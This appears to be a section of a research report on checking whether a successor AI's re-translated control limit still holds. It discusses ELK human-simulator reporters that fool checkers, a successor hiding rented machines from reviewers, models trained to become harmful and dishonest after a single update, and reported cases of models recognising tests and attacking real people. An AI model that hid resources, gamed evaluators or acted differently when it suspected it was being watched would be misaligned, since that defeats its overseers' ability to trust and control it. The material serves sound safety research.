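| Prediction for "switch" | S·S·S = S | S |
| Sensor reading | (1 1)·S = (1 1) | (1 1) |
| Round trip | S·S = I | I |
| "Never enter room A" | (1 0)·S = (0 1) | (1 0) |

A map that swaps rooms A and B scores as well as the correct map, because every prediction is still correct and translating either room and then translating it back gives the original room. But the translated constraint now forbids room B and lets the agent walk into room A, which the original constraint forbade.

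A single labelled case, recorded by somebody who knows which room is which, would expose the error, but a small physical difference between the rooms might not. Suppose a thermometer reads "warm" 60% of the time in room A and 40% of the time in room B. The swap then has a total divergence of about 0.47 bits, compared with zero for the correct map. But any small step from the swap towards the correct map worsens the predictions about movement more than it improves those about temperature, so a search that accepts only improvements would stay at the swap.

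The round trip should start in the parent's terms. If it starts in the successor's terms, it can fail harmlessly, because the successor distinguishes owned machines from rented ones, while the parent has one state for all machines under control. Letting the successor translate in both directions is also risky, because it could make a mistake on the way out and undo it on the way back, which would hide the mistake.

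### Cases on which rival rules disagree

A more demanding check uses situations in which two plausible rules give different answers. The developers list the rules, find or build a situation that distinguishes each pair, and ask the person with authority over the limit to label it. One rented machine and one idle machine are enough to distinguish the four rules for control.

Developers can build cases that distinguish the candidate rules far more efficiently than they can find them by random sampling. If 30 of a million machines are rented, they would have to draw about 100,000 at random for a 95% chance of seeing a rented one. Each yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of candidate rules, so developers need at least six labeled cases to identify the right one among the 64 rules that fit three formerly coinciding features.

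The case for this check is mostly logical. Two rules that disagree about a situation can't both be right, so labeling that situation eliminates at least one of them. There is little evidence on how well developers can list the rival rules, and the check can't separate rules that nobody has thought of.

Some evidence suggests that testers should watch what a system does in such cases as well as ask it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to its test. In simulated replications, the model frequently attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A successor could likewise give a good definition of control and still act on a different one.

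### Changing the concept inside the model

Developers can also test whether the successor uses what the new rule measures. Suppose the rule is a probe that detects "under control" from a pattern of activations. The developers alter the activations in a copy of the successor so that the probe classifies machine 7, which the copy doesn't control, as controlled. If the copy starts sending jobs to machine 7, it uses the pattern as the rule assumes. If its behavior doesn't change, the probe may be detecting something that only accompanies control, such as the machine's name.

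*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a 2026 paper on training models for stronger oversight, reviews earlier work in which researchers found directions in activation space that track whether a statement is true, without using labels for the model's internal states. The paper concludes that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. This makes it plausible that looking inside the model would reveal something useful, but it doesn't show that an intervention can verify a translated constraint.

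An intervention test can also give the wrong result if it relies on a translator's answers. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, explains how. Suppose a translator, asked about the successor's internal state, says that machine 7 is not under control. The tester makes the smallest change to that state that gets the translator to say it is, reruns the rest of the computation, and asks the translator whether the successor can now run jobs on machine 7. A person then judges whether the answers are consistent.

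ARC's counterexample is a translator that checks one fixed part of the state. If somebody has tampered with that part, the translator gives the answers a person would expect if machine 7 were under control. Altering that one part is a smaller change than altering the successor's whole representation of machine 7, so a search for the smallest change will find it, and the answers will be consistent.

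A check based on the successor's behaviour is harder to fool in this way, because a coded instruction to the translator shouldn't make the successor send any jobs. But even a successful intervention shows only that the successor treats a machine as usable, not that the limit should cover that machine.

### A translator that predicts the checker's answer

The checks so far depend on people who can tell whether an answer is right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers cases where people can't tell. It describes an AI model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may contain the information that the camera picture is false, and the problem is to get that information out.

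*ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A *reporter* reads the predicting model's internal state and answers people's questions. People train it on situations they understand, but *ELK Proposal* points out that two very different reporters both minimise the training loss. One is a *direct translator*, which reports what the model represents as true, and the other is a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would conclude from the sensors.

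ARC illustrates the difference with a diamond on a pedestal. In one world the diamond is safe, and in another a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show the same footage as in the first. The direct translator answers yes in the first world and no in the second when asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, while the human simulator answers yes in both. Someone who sees only the footage would mark the simulator correct both times.

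For the machine limit, suppose the successor gets its 30 rented machines by doing work for the supplier, which keeps the only records of them. A direct translator counts 40 machines. A simulator of the developers' reviewer counts 10, because the reviewer can see only the 10 machines for which the successor holds credentials. When the rentals appear in the company's records, both translators count 40, so the developers can't tell the two apart by adding labelled cases from those records. This problem is separate from splintering, because the person in charge has already decided that rented machines count. The successor has a definite number of machines, but the reviewer can't see all of them.

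ARC invited solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Several proposals resemble checks that developers might use on a re-translation. One is to train many reporters and keep those that agree. ARC objects that this helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. If training tends to produce human simulators, the simulators will agree and the check will keep them.

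Another proposal is to look for abrupt changes in a translator's answers. In a series of robberies, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, first in one second, then in half a second, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, too quickly for a viewer to notice. The direct translator's descriptions of the ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, but the human simulator's answer suddenly changes to "the diamond is safe." ARC doubts that this can become a general training method, because it is hard to define a small change inside a model. For example, if the model stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.

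Developers can still borrow the idea for a test in which they control the facts. They could give a copy of the successor 30 rented machines in a simulated company, in addition to 10 others, and gradually remove the evidence of the rentals. The invoices would at first list every rented machine, then give only a total, and finally disappear. The correct count stays at 40. If the translator's count falls to 10 when the invoices disappear, it was tracking the invoices rather than the machines.

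The proposal closest to repeated re-translation trains a sequence of reporters R₁, R₂, ..., R_N for increasingly capable predicting models M₁, M₂, ..., M_N. If M₁ is simple enough, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer, so R₁ is probably honest. Each later reporter then has to differ as little as possible from the one before it. The hope is that updating a direct translator always takes a smaller change than turning it into a human simulator.

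ARC's counterexample is a model that learns a new way of making predictions. At first, the model might give the new method 1% of the weight and the old method 99%. An honest reporter immediately needs a new component to interpret the new method, even though that method hardly affects the answers yet. If simulating a person is simpler than interpreting the new method, the smallest change produces a reporter that translates directly from the old method and simulates a person for the new one.

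A renewed rule for the machine limit could go wrong in the same way. It might correctly use the successor's model to determine which machines are owned, but count rented machines by what a reviewer would find in the accounts. It would then pass every old case and fail on the discovery that made the renewal necessary. This suggests developers should test each newly acquired concept separately, even when the new rule is almost the same as the last.

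ARC's counterexamples concern the worst case. They assume that simulating a person is simpler than translating, and they don't show how often training produces a simulator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. It defines the problem formally with causal diagrams and shows that, under certain circumstances, developers can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly by providing correct feedback in training. For the machine limit, that feedback would come from staged cases in which the developers know about every rental.

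*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. ARC had considered similar proposals and worried that a model would learn how the available evaluators behave at each level of quality. Its answers for a level that no real evaluator had reached could then be badly wrong.

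### An automatic method with a guarantee

Developers might prefer software that extends the labels to new cases by itself and never makes the dangerous error of answering "yes" when the truth is "no". The online discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* examines an argument that no such method could exist. Suppose a method never makes that error, although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes", and it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people labelled. The developers could add that case to the labels and run the method again to get another such case.

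If this continued far enough, a limited set of labels would settle cases that people don't yet understand. The argument's proposer finds that implausible, because extending a concept to a strange new case depends on what people value about it. For example, if surgery turned a pet dog into its mirror image, its organs would all be sound, but it would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. A diamond turned into its mirror image would be as good as before. Labels for healthy dogs and safe diamonds don't include the reason this change matters for the dog but not for the diamond.

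One commenter replied that repetition can't create information. Whatever the method learns in round 50 must follow from the original labels, so the method could in principle have learned it in round one. Each new label is also less certain than the labels people supplied. If each round is 99% reliable and errors are independent across rounds, a chain of 100 rounds is free of error only about 37% of the time. The proposer agreed that no method can learn more than the labels contain, but said this doesn't settle how much they contain. The argument is still an intuition and has not been formally proved.

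Another commenter showed that a method can keep improving forever without reaching a difficult case. Suppose the method classifies essays and has labels only for those up to a certain length. Each round, it could learn to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay, and so classify new cases correctly that are no harder than the old ones.

For a safety constraint, the most useful reply is that a method can answer "ambiguous" to some questions, and a planner can then look for actions whose results are clearly acceptable. The proposer objects that knowing when to answer "ambiguous" also requires knowledge of people's values. That may be true in general, but developers can still test whether a method gives that answer on questions they know are open. Before anyone had decided whether to permit rented machines, a good translator would have marked them as undecided. The developers should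 have rejected a translator that confidently permitted them, even if the eventual decision was to permit them.

### A check before an update

A passed check applies only to the version of the successor that was tested. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a black-box test, which looks only at inputs and outputs, can reveal little about the next version. The paper defines a set O of forbidden input-output pairs, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a helpful answer. A model is statically aligned if it produces none of these pairs. It is robust to a set of training data V if it still produces none after one gradient update on V, whatever the step size.

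The theorem covers any non-empty O and V, under mild technical conditions. Networks with different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training, so static alignment doesn't imply robustness, and no black-box test can certify robustness, even with unlimited queries.

Two networks that behave identically can respond differently to the same training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. In version P the weights are 1 and 1, and in version Q they are 10 and 0.1. Both return every input unchanged, so no black-box test can distinguish them. Suppose we then train each to output 1.1 for an input of 1, using one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. The change in each weight is proportional to the other weight. P's weights both become 1.01, so its output for that input rises to about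 1.02. Q's become 10.001 and 0.2, so its output rises to about 2. A rule forbidding outputs above 1.5 for that input would still hold for P but not for Q.

The proof does the same with matrices. It replaces two successive layers W₁ and W₂ with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, which leaves their product unchanged, and chooses A so that one update produces a particular forbidden output. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden outputs that can be hidden in a network has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters.

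Bakman and colleagues then built language models that behave this way, using the training objective

L(θ; X⁺, Y⁺) + L(θ − η∇L(θ); X⁻, Y⁻)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. The first term rewards acceptable answers from the current model. The second rewards forbidden answers from the model as it would be after one update on 32 harmless, general-purpose instructions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. All scores run from 0 to 1.

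| Test | Ordinary model, before and after the update | Prepared model, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 0.975, 0.973 | 0.954, 0.085 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 0.588, 0.582 | 0.549, 0.062 |
| Recall of private facts it should withhold | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The trivia test measures honesty, because the researchers had trained the prepared model to give deliberately false answers after the update. A second model, Mistral-7B, gave similar results. On the same set of harmful requests, the prepared Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one before the update, scoring 0.948 against 0.852. After the update, the prepared model scored 0.044.

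The trigger was fairly general. Different examples from the same collection of instructions also worked, and another collection worked in most cases. Mathematics problems had little effect. With a step ten times smaller, the researchers couldn't produce a model that passed the tests and failed afterwards.

To measure the effect of scale, they trained the Llama model, with trainable add-ons of different sizes, to hide random sequences of text until an update. The largest number of sequences it could hide rose roughly in line with the add-on's size. This agrees with the second theorem, although the experiment varied the trainable part of one model and didn't compare small models with large ones.

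Bakman and colleagues created this fragility deliberately and leave open whether ordinary training ever produces it, so their result doesn't show that a typical successor is one update away from ignoring its limit. But it does mean that passing a test can't count as evidence about later versions, especially if the successor or an outsider with a reason to loosen the limit can influence its training.

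The theorem doesn't cover tests that inspect the weights or try out an update. Before approving a re-translation, developers could train a copy of the successor on data like those in its next scheduled updates and repeat the checks on the copy. The trial data have to resemble the real data, since a trial with mathematics problems would have missed most of the failures above.

### When the system suspects a test

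Behavioural checks also assume that a copy under test acts as the deployed system would, an assumption that is becoming harder to rely on. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

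A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema reviews what Anthropic has published on this. In its automated audits, Anthropic linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema finds little or no estimate of how much those choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

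In the worst case, only the runs in which the successor doesn't suspect a test count as evidence. If it passes 300 behavioural tests but suspects a test in 96% of them, only 12 runs count, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 22%. The developers would need about 7,500 runs to bring the bound back to 1%. Even then, the bound holds only if the successor always reveals its suspicions and the situations in which it has none are typical of its work.

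Developers don't need to discount a failed test in the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it believed it was in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for that belief. If a copy of the successor rents more machines than its limit allows and explains that the supplier was obviously fake, the developers should still count that as a failure.

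One partial remedy is to run the new rule on the successor's real work for a while before enforcing it, and compare its counts with the suppliers' own records. The successor then has no artificial setting to recognise. The comparison would be slow and would cover only the situations that arose, so it can supplement the staged tests but not replace them.

### A checking procedure

For the machine limit, the developers could combine these checks as follows. The numbers and blocking rules are suggestions inferred from the arguments above, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

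| Check | Who holds the cases | What blocks the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 600 fresh cases of control and 600 of no control | A team that didn't fit the rule | Any controlled machine it misses, or more false counts than the agreed rate |
| Round trip from the parent's terms | The engineers who keep the parent's model | "Under control" and "not under control" merge or change places |
| Cases that separate rival rules | The person with authority over the limit | An answer that contradicts a signed decision, or a confident answer to an open question |
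| Changing the concept in a copy | Evaluators with access to its activations | The copy's use of machines doesn't change |
| Staged rentals with disappearing records | The team that holds the fresh cases | The count falls when the records do |
| The same checks after trial updates | The same people | Any failure that wasn't there before |

Neither the successor nor the engineers who fit the rule should see the fresh test cases. If the engineers learn of a case because the rule failed on it, they can use it for fitting, but the team has to replace it in the test. A named person outside the group that profits from the successor's work should have the power to block the rule.

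If the rule misses one machine in 600, developers should find out why before accepting the result, even though it is statistically compatible with a miss rate as low as 0.1%. The missed machine may belong to a kind that the other 599 cases don't include. Until developers know why the rule missed it, the successor stays under the strictest reading of the limit.

A translator that simulates a very well-informed checker could still pass every check in the table, because the developers compare each answer with what at least one of them knows, including the facts they arranged in the staged cases. It would give wrong answers only when the successor gained computing power in a way that none of them could detect or had thought to stage. Testing more cases of the same sort would not help rule out such a translator. The developers could reduce this uncertainty with better ways of observing what the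 successor does, or limit the damage with a fixed spending cap.
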